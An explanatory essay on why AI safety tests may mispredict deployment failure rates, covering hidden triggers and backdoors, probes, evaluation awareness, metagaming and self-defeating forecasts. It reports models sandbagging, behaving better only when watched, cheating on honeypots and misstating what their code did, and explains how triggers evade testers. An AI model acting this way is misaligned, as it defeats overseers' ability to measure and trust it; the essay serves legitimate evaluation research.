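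If no better detector is possible, 70 points is also the largest gap the system can produce. To see why, treat its failures as a detector. An observer who guesses "test" whenever the system does not fail has a hit rate of 1 − test failure rate and a false-alarm rate of 1 − deployment failure rate. The difference is

(1 − test failure rate) − (1 − deployment failure rate) = deployment failure rate − test failure rate

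The gap therefore cannot exceed what the best possible detector achieves:

deployment failure rate ≤ test failure rate + largest possible (hit rate − false-alarm rate)

The last term is the total variation distance between what the system sees in tests and what it sees in deployment. It is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they never overlap. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026) applies the same standard limit to monitors that must detect a failing agent from a partial record of its run.

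Weak clues that a task is a test add up over a long run. Suppose a clue appears in 55% of the steps of a test and 45% of the steps of a real task, independently at each step. After one step, the system's rate of any given behaviour can differ by at most 10 percentage points between tests and real tasks. If the system counts the clues over 100 steps, the difference can reach about 68 points.

### How closely tests must resemble real use

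A developer can certify a failure rate near 1 in 10,000 from tests alone only if the system's hit rate (the share of tests it labels as tests) and false-alarm rate (the share of real chats it labels as tests) differ by less than 0.01 percentage points. If they differ by one point, 10,000 tests without a failure put the upper bound on the deployment failure rate at 1.03% instead of 0.03%. In a study by Williams and colleagues, GPT-5.2 labelled replayed and real chats as tests at rates only 0.3 points apart, but that difference, if it is real, is 30 times the 0.01-point limit.

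Showing that a difference is small enough takes a lot of data. For a detector that labels about half of all cases "test", a developer would need roughly 135 million tests and as many real uses to establish with 95% confidence that its advantage is below 0.01 percentage points. That result would apply only to this detector, and the model might have a better one. Such measurements therefore give a minimum for how well the model can tell tests from real use, but the bound requires a maximum.

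The same problem affects other measurements. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares how often a model mentions being tested in safety tests and in deployment, and notes that failing to mention a test is not evidence that the model hasn't noticed it. Developers can also sort tasks into categories and compare how common each is in tests and in deployment. But *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) states that this measures the difference between the two only at the level of detail of the chosen categories. If 60% of the tasks are coding in both, the measured difference is zero, even if every coding test mentions the same invented company.

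Santos-Grueiro restates the limit using mutual information, I, which measures how much the system's observations reveal about whether it is in a test:

gap ≤ √(2I)

This calculation treats tests and real uses as equally likely and measures I in nats, where knowing for certain which one is happening is worth 0.69. The 80%-and-10% detector extracts about 0.28 nats, so the formula limits the gap to 74 points, slightly above the true 70. The formula can guarantee a gap below 1 in 10,000 only if the system's observations reveal less than 5 billionths of a nat. Santos-Grueiro (2026) acknowledges in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* that nobody can generally calculate I for long interactions.

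That paper instead tries to train the clues away. A small classifier, called a probe, predicts the situation from the model's activations, and training pushes the model to make the probe fail. In one experiment, the user's persona stood in for the difference between test and deployment. The model had learned to agree with a false claim when the user was a flat-earther but not when the user was a scientist. As the training pressure rose, the probe's accuracy fell to chance, but the model kept agreeing with flat-earthers until the pressure was much higher. The model could evidently still use a clue that the probe could no longer detect.

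### A trigger that appears in one test in a million

A hidden trigger is a feature of the input that switches on the target behaviour. For a system that behaves well only when it detects a test, the trigger is the absence of any sign of testing. Suppose one test in a million happens to contain the trigger. The probability that 10,000 tests all miss it is

(1 − 1/1,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 99%

If a trigger appears in one in a million tests, a developer would need about 3 million tests for a 95% chance of including it at least once. But every use in deployment could contain the trigger, which would make it a million times more common there than in the tests. In that case, neither multiplying the test bound on the failure rate by a million nor reweighting the test results gives a useful limit on the failure rate in deployment.

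A better grader does not help either. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) proves that if two versions of a system differ on a share ε of tests, no analysis of the results of N tests can improve the chance of telling them apart by more than N × ε. Here the limit is 1 percentage point, whether the grader is a simple rule or the most capable model available, because in 99% of cases the two versions produce the same test results.

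### The limits paper of February 2026

Srivastava (2026) presents a set of theorems about this case in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, a preprint from Johns Hopkins University. Srivastava measures harm as a loss between 0 and 1. If the loss is 1 when the target behaviour occurs and 0 otherwise, the average loss is the failure rate.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
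|---|---|---|
| m | number of tests | 10,000 |
| ε | share of tests that contain the trigger | 1 in a million |
| δ | share of deployment uses that contain the trigger | 100% |
| L | difference in average loss with and without the trigger | 1 |

For fixed testing, in which testers draw all their cases at random from the test distribution, the theorem compares a safe model with one that differs only on the trigger. Whatever method the testers use to estimate the deployment failure rate, their average error for at least one of the two models is at least

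(δL/4) × (1 − ε)^m

In the example, the theorem guarantees an error of at least about 25 percentage points, and the true minimum is nearly twice that. When the test results are identical, an estimate of 30% is 30 points too high for the safe model and 70 points too low for the unsafe one. The average error is 50 points, and it is the same for any other estimate between 0 and 100%. The error shrinks as δ does. If only 1% of deployment uses contain the trigger, the theorem guarantees only that the error is at least 0.25 points.

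The trigger can also be something ordinary. One of Srivastava's examples is a self-driving car that was tested in hardly any snow and then bought by someone who lives where it snows all winter.

Adaptive testers choose each query in light of the answers so far. The theorem for them uses a trigger scattered at random over all possible inputs, so that every new query has the same chance ε of containing it, however cleverly the testers choose. The minimum error is

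(εL/4) × (1 − mε)

With the same numbers, this is about 1 in 4 million, far too small to affect most decisions. The error depends on ε instead of δ because a trigger scattered at random is, on average, as rare in deployment as in the tests. The theorem therefore does not show that adaptive testers would be badly wrong about deployment. Srivastava recognises this and attributes the large gap to deployment environments that contain information the testers lack.

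The cryptographic theorem concerns such an environment and relies on functions that are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse without a secret key. Someone with the key could put the trigger into every deployment input, while testers without the key would have almost no chance of producing the trigger in any feasible number of queries. The result depends on a standard but unproven cryptographic assumption and on testers being unable to compute the function themselves. Because someone has to keep supplying the trigger, the theorem describes deliberate sabotage better than a model that detects signs of testing.

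### Escaping the limits with a probe

Testers who can see inside the network might detect the trigger directly. Srivastava assumes they have a probe that labels whether the trigger is active, and measures its quality, γ, as the share of triggered inputs it catches minus the share of other inputs it wrongly flags. The paper claims that testers can estimate the deployment failure rate to within a tolerance t, with a probability of at least 1 − η, if they have

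18/(γ²t²) × ln(12/η)

samples from deployment and as many from tests. With γ at 0.7 and 95% confidence, a tolerance of 10 percentage points takes about 20,000 samples of each kind, and a tolerance of 1 point takes about 2 million. A tolerance of 1 in 10,000 takes about 20 billion. The formula does not contain ε, so it makes no difference how rare the trigger is in tests.

This is possible only because the testers know the probe's error rates and have a fair sample of deployment inputs. The result depends mostly on the second assumption, because testers with such a sample could run the model on it and grade the answers. About 18,000 inputs would give a tolerance of 1 point without any probe. Testers do not have such a sample before release.

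The proof also wrongly omits a factor from its correction for the probe's mistakes, namely the share of uses that contain the trigger. Suppose 1% of uses contain it, the model fails on all of those and no others, and the probe catches 80% of triggered inputs and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. The true failure rate is 1%, but the formula as written approaches about −1.8% as testers collect more samples. The paper therefore does not establish its claim about sample size. Its estimate of how often the trigger is active is still valid, because it uses the same correction that testers use for a grader's mistakes.

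The probe's error rates are also hard to measure. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. A model trained to misbehave on a trigger phrase may only be showing a conditioned reflex, and a model told to play a deceiver may only be following instructions. A probe that works on these examples may not work on a model that deceives for its own reasons.

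### From possible systems to likely ones

These theorems are about the worst system that could exist, and Srivastava states that they do not imply that typical trained models have hidden triggers. Santos-Grueiro proves that behaviour in tests cannot identify how a model will act elsewhere, but the proof assumes that there are two possible models that agree on every test and differ outside the tests, which is nearly the conclusion. This assumption is easy to satisfy in principle, and Santos-Grueiro trained a small Llama model to comply with a rule only when the prompt explicitly identified the task as an evaluation. But the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training produces such a model.

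*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence that hidden conditions can arise without anyone planting them. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless chat. On standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of its answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. When the instructions asked for answers formatted as Python code, as in the insecure examples, the share rose to 25%. It was still 22% when only a fifth of the data was insecure code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with poisonous ingredients. The model gave misaligned answers to 8.7% of requests about boredom on a fishing trip but to none about boredom on a road trip.

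Dubiński and colleagues describe their set-up as small-scale and artificial, and their triggers were cues from the training data rather than signs of a test. Still, their experiments suggest that hidden conditions are more than a mathematical curiosity.

A forecaster therefore has to estimate the probability that the hidden trigger exists, and clean tests barely change that estimate. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the model has a trigger that will be present every time it is used in deployment and will make it fail each time. After 10,000 clean tests, that chance is 0.99%. The expected failure rate in deployment is still about 1 in 100, however low the upper bound on the failure rate under test conditions. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates more generally how rare a failure has to be before no feasible number of clean tests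 is informative, and concludes that other kinds of evidence are then needed. Combining many test suites may not help, because a model that applies one strategy whenever it detects a test gives much the same evidence in all of them.

### Evidence from training and internals

To bring that 1% below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs evidence that would look different if the trigger existed. The developer can start with the training record, which shows whether outsiders could have slipped in poisoned data, whether harmful examples shared a distinctive format, and whether training rewarded the model for behaving differently under test. The record can also suggest which triggers to try. In the experiments with insecure code, random questions would almost certainly have missed the right formatting instruction, but someone who had read the training data could have put it in every test.

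Further training can also reveal hidden behaviour. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a contest in which one team built models that hid their abilities unless the prompt contained a password, and another team tried to identify those models. The models evaded black-box detection by imitating weaker models, but training them on a single correct demonstration of a task revealed the hidden ability in every case. Probes of the models' internals were promising but poorly calibrated, so the testers had trouble trusting them. The paper warns that models which hide their abilities through their own reasoning may be harder to expose. A hidden ability is also easier to demonstrate than a hidden tendency to do harm.

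The value of such a method depends on how much more often it provokes failures in unsafe models than in safe ones. Kaur gives an illustration, with invented rates, in which a procedure provokes failures in 90% of attempts on an unsafe model and 10% of attempts on a safe one. A single clean result then divides the odds that the model is unsafe by nine, and three independent clean results would reduce the developer's 1% to about 1 in 72,000. Measuring real rates requires models that have known triggers and resemble the one under test.

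Evidence from a system's internals could come from a probe with known error rates, or from a mechanistic estimate of the kind ARC is trying to develop. In the worst case, neither would work. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that, under cryptographic assumptions, someone can hide a trigger so well that even a person with all the weights cannot feasibly detect it.

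They therefore study the easier task of deciding whether a particular incoming input is the trigger. Given unlimited computation, a defender can learn the model's normal behaviour from its answers to ordinary inputs, then check whether its answer to the new input fits. This works if the trigger is rare enough relative to the variety of behaviour the model could have learned, so the rarity that hides a trigger from testers helps the defender here. Under realistic limits on computation, they found a fast defence for small decision trees but proved, under cryptographic assumptions, that none exists for programs in general. A large neural network could in principle contain such a program, but this does not show that ordinary training would ever produce one.

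## How current models behave when they recognise a test

A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention it and still behave as it would have anyway. Researchers therefore have to measure separately whether a model can tell tests from real use, whether it says so, and whether this changes its behaviour. Only a change in behaviour biases a forecast, and it is the hardest of the three to measure.

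### Asking the model

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it a transcript and ask whether it comes from one. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with 1,000 transcripts from 61 datasets. According to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*, they scored nine models on a scale where 0.5 means random guessing and 1 means perfect accuracy. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 0.83 overall and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. On plain chats, the best models scored only 0.71 to 0.77, while human reviewers scored 0.81. Models could often tell what a test was for, too. When told that a transcript came from a test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the test's purpose 93% of the time.

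These scores show that the transcripts contain enough clues for a model to tell tests from real use when asked to, but a model working on a task might not detect them. Being asked is also a clue, and some models used it. All nine models mistook real use for a test too often, and these errors limit how much behaviour can differ between tests and real use.

### Reading its reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, so developers can use another model to count how often that reasoning mentions a test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* found that Beam mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety tests as in deployment, but more often in jailbreak tests, in which someone tries to talk the model out of its rules. This was partly because Beam sometimes noted that the user was attempting a jailbreak, and its developers think noting this may help it resist. A high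 count can therefore include suspicion of the user that would be just as useful in deployment.

A low count of mentions of testing can also mislead, because a model may describe a test in unexpected words. During the training of OpenAI's o3, the model increasingly used terms such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator" for whatever might be grading it. It also used "Redwood", the name of an AI safety organisation, for many things related to deception, evaluation or alignment. Researchers needed extensive manual review to spot these terms, which a search for the word "test" would miss.

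### Reading its activations

Probes of a model's activations can distinguish test-like inputs from deployment-like ones, even when the model's reasoning doesn't mention a test. This shows that the information is present in the network, but the model may never use it.

To check methods for detecting whether a model has recognised a test, researchers need a model whose recognition they can verify. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model that puts a marker in its answers when it infers that it is being tested, after training that suppresses any mention of the test in its reasoning. It infers this from ordinary cues in the prompt rather than from a planted trigger. Researchers can compare a detector's results with the marker, though this only tests detection of a behaviour they trained into the model.

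Anthropic tries to measure whether recognising a test affects what a model does. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internals examines each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scores the transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that the internal evidence connects the model's awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the results from Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos 5.2. The model scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

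cheema objects that Anthropic gives almost no estimate of the direction or size of the effect. This is a serious omission for a forecaster. The 43% could consist of cases in which the model refused something harmful that it would otherwise have done, or of cases in which it did something reckless because it thought nothing was at stake. The first would make the forecast too low and the second would make it too high.

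*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) suggests treating evaluation awareness as several partly related phenomena, because nobody can reliably infer what a model will say from its internal representations, or what it will do from what it says. The measurements support this view, so a forecaster cannot use a single awareness score to decide how far to adjust a failure rate.

### Metagaming

A model can also think about being graded without deciding whether it is in a test. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about how it is being graded or watched, beyond the task it was given. For example, a model is metagaming if it obeys an instruction not to use code only because a monitor might see the code, whether or not there is a monitor.

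One stretch of o3's training, before any safety training, rewarded the model for solving problems. Over that stretch, the share of alignment-test runs in which the model's reasoning mentioned an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although none of this training used such tests. In capability tests the share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense increased in both kinds of test.

Reasoning about the test increased over training even in a scenario where the length of the reasoning stayed roughly constant, so longer reasoning does not fully explain the increase. The increase also depended on incentives. In one scenario, it occurred when the model learned that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment, which gave it a reason to sandbag (deliberately underperform). It did not occur in a version where scoring below the threshold would block deployment.

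Safety training followed, with very different results in different scenarios. The table compares the model at the end of the problem-solving stage with the released o3:

| Scenario | Runs with metagaming | Runs with misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| A high score blocks deployment | 23.5% → 54.5% | 1.7% → 10.8% |
| Readings exceed a limit, and the model is under pressure to falsify them | 54.9% → 2.7% | 95.2% → 0.7% |
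| The coding task is impossible | 62.1% → 58.3% | not reported |

The second row may show a success, but Schoen and Nitishinskaya cannot yet tell whether the model learned to act well for good reasons or learned to stop writing its metagaming down. Training a model directly against such reasoning has the same problem, since it might only teach the model to avoid detection.

Manual review of real use confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT replies. The two samples come from different models, so the rates are not comparable. Even rare metagaming could matter if good behaviour depends on it. A model that behaves well only when it expects monitoring might misbehave when it believes nobody keeps a customer's data.

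### Changing what the model believes

To find out whether recognising a test changes a model's behaviour, researchers have to change that recognition and keep everything else the same. They can do this by altering the prompt, the model's written reasoning or its activations.

The prompt is the easiest thing to change. *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (2026) explicitly told 20 models that the questions were testing alignment, and all of them became less willing to start a war. They mostly gave less weight to considerations that would justify war, and did not become more concerned about every human cost. An evaluator who looked only at the average answer would have seen just a uniform improvement.

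But in most tests the model is not told that it is being tested, and a model that is told may take this as a request for cautious answers. The study recommends comparing obvious test settings with less obvious ones.

Experiments that edit a model's reasoning have given mixed results. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* reports that Schoen and colleagues found in 2025 that inserting or deleting thoughts about a test changed how often models took covert actions. It also reports that Knecht and colleagues found in 2026 that such edits had at most small effects on the answers of reasoning models with public weights. A small effect does not prove that recognition is harmless, because a model that has recognised the test from the prompt may still recognise it after the sentence mentioning it is deleted.

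Steering, or adding or subtracting a chosen direction in a model's activations, can in principle also work when a model recognises a test without saying so. In a 2025 experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to add a harmless kind of annotation to its code only during tests. Steering then made it write code as it would in deployment, even when the prompt contained a clear sign of a test. The researchers knew what result steering should produce because they had trained the model to behave differently in tests.

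For ordinary models, nobody knows the right result. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that steering test awareness changed how often models complied with harmful requests, but the size of the change, and whether compliance rose or fell, varied between models. Steering may also change more than a model's belief that it is being tested. Safety tests contain many harmful requests, so a steering direction associated with "this is a test" may partly represent "this is harmful", and subtracting it could weaken refusals for that reason alone. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) tries to separate the two by intervening on individual neurons.

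### Six models that did worse in the test

In a study published for OpenAI on 3 November 2026, Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen found that models behaved worse when they knew they were in a test, contrary to what most people expect. They compared how six models responded to warnings in a test and in comparable situations taken from anonymised Codex logs. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, the news site Infobae reported.

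The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. The rates for real cases are hundreds of times higher than the 0.01% rate of metagaming found in Codex conversations. The two studies used different models, and Hsu and Arnesen chose real cases that resembled their test, while the Codex figure came from a sample of general traffic and counted only metagaming that a reviewer had confirmed. An awareness rate therefore means little without a description of the cases and the counting method.

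Models succeeded much more often when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings (61.3% of the time) than when they thought it was about resisting prompt injection (22.8%). A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker has planted in material the model reads, such as a web page or a file, and the model should ignore it. A model that mistakes a genuine warning for a planted one will ignore it too, and may do so because it is trying to behave well.

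The overall success rate was 46.1%. If every attempt had succeeded as often as those in which the model correctly guessed what was being tested, the rate would have been about 15 percentage points higher. That is more than the smallest gap between test and real use but less than half the largest, so wrong guesses probably do not explain the whole gap. The guesses may also partly reflect the cases themselves. For instance, an oddly worded warning could both suggest an attack and be easier to dismiss. OpenAI claims only that what a model thinks is being tested can help explain the gap.

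Hsu and Arnesen caution that they studied only six models and could match test cases to real ones only approximately. Some of the gap could therefore exist because the test cases were harder. The study is still strong evidence against assuming that recognition always makes a model look safer. OpenAI adds that models which did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for comparing models even though it did not accurately predict how well each would do.

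### One line that cut cheating

A much smaller experiment on Claude Fable 5.2 points the other way. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave the model a honeypot, a task built to tempt it into an illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line reduced the rate only from 57% to 53%.

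Peralice describes the work as very tentative and says it took a couple of days. Because such runs are expensive, peralice tested only the most informative change from earlier experiments, so the result may not hold for other wordings or tasks. Peralice also dropped the post's original title, which called the model paranoid, in response to a comment.

On peralice's wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next most honest model. Some of the flagged runs at first looked like grading errors because Fable 5.2's description of its solution showed no cheating, but the numbers in its code differed from the ones it claimed to have used. The model also cheated on an ordinary coding task with exploitable flaws. It seems to peralice that the model lies and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the main change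 is in how it responds to recognisable honeypots.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as thezvi notes in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The drop from 34% to 7% therefore occurred in the model with the highest awareness score in Anthropic's audits. But that score rose only from 35% to 43% between versions, while the effect of the added line grew from 4 to 27 percentage points. A forecaster with only the awareness scores would not have expected such a large change in behaviour.

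### What Anthropic concedes

Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report acknowledges that the company's models sometimes recognised tests and changed their behaviour, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The report also accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, which would weaken behavioural tests as evidence of alignment. Similarly, if models understand Anthropic's monitoring better than the company thinks, it has less reason to be confident that they cannot exploit gaps in it.

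The Risk Report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on tests of dangerous abilities. A person could request this, or a model might choose to do it to improve its chances of deployment or reduce the monitoring it faces. Forecasts of what the model could do would then be too low.

Anthropic has made its tests more realistic, for instance by building scenarios from real internal transcripts, but it concedes that its measurements of evaluation awareness are imperfect. It therefore plans to keep other arguments for safety alongside the tests. These are substantial concessions from a developer that relies on behavioural tests, but they include no estimate of how much a model's failure rate changes when it recognises a test.

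### Correcting a forecast for recognition

If recognition changed behaviour by a stable amount, a developer could measure the change once and correct every later forecast. One way to measure it is to compare tests the model recognised with tests it did not. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests, and the model's reasoning mentions being tested in 400 of them. The model fails 8 of those (2%) and 36 of the other 600 (6%), for an overall failure rate of 4.4%. If the model almost never suspects a test in real use, the obvious correction is to raise the forecast from 4.4% to 6%.

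Now suppose the model recognised half of the 600 tests without saying so, and failed only 2% of those as well. Then 30 of the 36 failures came from the 300 tests it mistook for real use, and the right forecast is a 10% failure rate. The comparison can also mislead in the other direction, because the tests a model recognises may be cruder and contain weaker temptations, in which case it would have failed fewer of them even without recognising them.

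A developer could instead base the correction on earlier models. In the OpenAI study, adding 23.8 percentage points, the midpoint of the observed range of gaps, to a model's success rate in the test would shift the estimate in the right direction for all six models. But for a model that respected warnings in half its tests, the observed range implies a failure rate in real use of between 12.6% and 39.8%. The same correction would shift the estimate in the wrong direction for a model that behaves better when it recognises a test.

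A correction that works for one version of a model can be badly wrong for the next, as the two versions of Fable show. Fable 5.1's shortcut rate without the added line was 1.08 times its rate with the line. Applying that factor to Fable 5.2's rate of 7% with the line predicts 7.5% without it, but the measured rate was 34%. Even 34% may not be the rate in real use, since the model could have recognised some of the honeypots without being told.

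There are also reasons to expect such changes between models. The ability to recognise tests is still growing. Thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra. The awareness may also come from different stages of training in different models. The speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk on FAR.AI's website, thought it came mostly from alignment training in Claude Sonnet 4.5, but more from capability training in an OpenAI model. A developer that changes either stage could change how its next model reacts to tests. Rewording a test could also change a model's reaction by changing the purpose the model infers for the test.

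A developer can avoid some of these problems by running the same tests on the new model itself with the cues stronger, weaker and absent. If the failure rate barely changes, the forecast needs less correction, although the model may be reacting to a cue that nobody thought to vary. Replaying real conversations also gives the model fewer cues. The most direct check is to compare test results with live use, as Hsu and Arnesen did, but a developer can do this only after people have started using the model.

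## Systems that anticipate the forecast

A forecast can change the behaviour it describes. Suppose a developer publicly predicts that its model will ignore 5% of warnings, and the model later finds that figure on the web. If this leads the model to ignore 20%, the forecast has defeated itself. Other forecasts fulfil themselves, as when a rumour that a bank will fail makes its customers withdraw their money. A system might also work out a forecast that nobody has shown it and react to that. This problem can arise even if the system never recognises a test, because a forecast can be right until the system learns of it.

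### An agent that does the opposite

Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, imagined an agent that cares more about proving its forecaster wrong than about which option it ends up with. With n options it could choose at random, which would leave the forecaster a 1-in-n chance of being right. But if it knows everything the forecaster knows and has time to do the same calculation, it can do better:

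1. Suppose the forecaster's information implies that the agent will choose option A, and that this is true.
2. The agent has the same information, so it works out that the forecaster expects A.
3. It wants to prove the forecaster wrong, so it chooses something else.
4. The forecast is therefore false, which contradicts step 1. The information must imply either a false forecast or none at all.

The program D in the halting proof uses the same trick. Keeping the forecast secret or reversing it at the last minute does not help, because the agent would reconstruct both the forecast and the reversal. The agent may still obey exact laws, and someone could explain its choice afterwards. Scriven adds that it would be simple to program a computer to behave this way.

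### Whether both sides can finish

Lewis and Richardson (1966), in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, found that this proof has a hidden assumption, which is that the forecaster and the agent can both finish their calculations. The forecaster has to calculate what the agent will do, including the agent's attempt to calculate what the forecaster will do. If each needs to do more calculation than the other, they cannot both finish.

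If only the forecaster finishes its calculation, the agent cannot learn the forecast in time to defy it, and the forecast comes true. If only the agent has enough computing power, the forecaster cannot finish its forecast and has to guess. So for any forecaster there could be an agent it cannot predict, but this does not mean that some agent is unpredictable to every forecaster. This reply would not apply to an agent with no limit on its calculation. But against an equally unlimited forecaster, that agent would have to calculate for ever, and Lewis and Richardson do not accept that this is possible even in principle.

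Their reply defeats Scriven's general claim. It offers no protection once someone announces the forecast, because the agent then has nothing left to calculate.

### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

Scriven thought an agent could defeat statistical forecasts just as easily. If the forecaster predicts that the agent will choose certain options 30% of the time, it can choose them 70% of the time. But this method fails when the prediction is 50%, because the agent would then choose them 50% of the time, as predicted.

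Two papers published in 1954 had already made this point in general. One was Herbert Simon's *Bandwagon and underdog effects and the possibility of election predictions*, and the other was *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani. Let r(q) be the probability that a system shows the target behaviour after seeing the forecast q. The forecast is right if

r(q) = q

A forecast is a fixed point if it is still accurate after the system responds to it. Suppose a system sees a forecast that it will act with probability q, and then acts with probability 0.9 − 0.8q. A forecast of 20% would make it act 74% of the time. Solving 0.9 − 0.8q = q gives q = 0.5, so a forecast of 50% is accurate.

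If the system's reaction to the forecast has no jumps, a fixed point always exists, meaning a forecast q that equals how often the system acts when given that forecast. At q = 0 the system cannot act less often than forecast, and at q = 1 it cannot act more often, so the two must be equal at some q from 0 to 1.

Perdomo (2025) points out in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that the 1954 proofs show that a correct forecast exists but not how to find it. The obvious method is to publish a forecast, observe the result and publish that instead. In the example, this gives 20%, 74%, 31%, 65% and so on, coming within a percentage point of 50% after 16 corrections. The method can fail if the system reacts more steeply to the forecast. If the system's rate falls from 90% to 10% as the forecast rises from 40% to 60%, the correct forecast is still 50%, but a forecaster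 who starts at 51% gets 46%, then 66%, and then alternates between 10% and 90% forever. A forecaster who measured the system's rate across the whole range of forecasts could find the correct one directly.

### Reactions with a jump

Scriven argued against Simon that real reactions can change abruptly. Some voters might support a candidate while he seems to be losing and desert him as soon as the forecast passes 50%. Similarly, if a system acts exactly when q, the announced probability that it will act, is below 0.5, no single announced forecast is right, because the system always acts after a forecast of 49% and never after one of 50% or more.

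The jump can also come from how people respond to the forecast. Suppose a model fails in 2% of uses without a certain safeguard and 0.1% with it, and its developer adds the safeguard whenever the forecast is above 1%. A forecast of 2% then leads to a rate of 0.1%, and a forecast of 0.1% leads to a rate of 2%. No single forecast can be correct, even though the model has no information about the forecast. In this case, the developer can avoid the problem by forecasting the failure rate both with and without the safeguard.

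Economists still disagree about how often a correct public forecast exists. *Predictability and Reflexivity* (Grunberg, 1986) maintains that at least one exists in most self-defeating cases. In the model of markets in *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980), a statistically correct forecast may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data, even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

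### Choosing the forecast at random

A forecaster is calibrated if events given a 30% chance happen 30% of the time, events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time, and so on. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), David Oakes proved that no fixed rule for turning past outcomes into the next forecast is calibrated on every possible sequence of outcomes.

An opponent who knows the forecasting rule can calculate each forecast in advance. The opponent then makes the event happen if the forecast is below 50% and prevents it otherwise, so every forecast misses by at least 50 percentage points.

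In *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998), Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that a forecaster can escape this by drawing each forecast at random. The opponent may know the forecaster's method and the whole record, but has to settle the outcome before seeing the draw. A later version of the method works as follows:

1. Allow only whole percentages as forecasts. For each one, keep a record of whether it has been too low or too high overall.
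2. If the record for some percentage balances, announce that percentage.
3. Otherwise, find two neighbouring percentages where the lower one has been too low and the higher one too high. Such a pair must exist, because 0% can never be too high and 100% can never be too low.
4. Toss a weighted coin to choose between them. The weights ensure that, whichever outcome the opponent has chosen, the expected improvement in one record makes up for the expected damage to the other.

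In the long run, the forecaster is calibrated to within about a percentage point, whatever the opponent does.

A randomly drawn forecast must stay hidden until the system has decided whether to act. A system that sees the forecast can act whenever it is 49% and refrain whenever it is 51%. Each forecast is then off by about 50 percentage points, even though their average of 50% matches how often the system acts.

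Perdomo accepts this weaker kind of success and proves that a forecaster can achieve it efficiently, even if the reaction to the forecast has jumps. His forecasts pass a chosen set of statistical tests, each of which must treat nearly equal forecasts nearly alike, so no test can separate 49.9% from 50.1%. Guaranteeing a small error requires many observations. For one test at 95% confidence, his bound on the average error is about 8 percentage points after 10,000 observed outcomes, and reducing it to 0.01 percentage points would take about 6 billion outcomes.

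### What calibration leaves out

Calibration may be almost no guide to how well a forecaster predicts the one case that matters. Suppose a model that manages a company's backups deletes them on one day in 100. A forecaster who says 1% every day is perfectly calibrated. A forecaster who says 100% on the day of the deletion and 0% on every other day is too, but only the second forecaster's predictions would let the company save its files.

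A long-run average can also hide a few large misses. Suppose the forecasts are calibrated over 99,990 routine tasks, but the system does the opposite of the forecast on the ten highest-stakes tasks. Those ten change the average error over all 100,000 tasks by at most 0.01 percentage points.

Perdomo uses a stricter standard called multicalibration, which also requires forecasts to be calibrated within chosen groups of cases. Grouping the high-stakes tasks would expose the problem if there were enough of them, but with only ten, the forecaster has little to learn from before the harm occurs.

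### Opponents who predict each other

Developers usually act on their forecasts, for instance by putting monitors where they expect trouble, and the system may respond to those actions. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (Foster and Young, 2001) studies two players who each try to predict the other.

Foster and Young use the game of matching pennies as their example. A and B each turn a coin to heads or tails. A wins if the coins match, and B wins if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, each player's best strategy is to choose heads half the time, and each can correctly predict that the other will do so. They replace the dollar with different treats, such as an ice cream if both coins show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. Neither player knows how much the other likes each treat.

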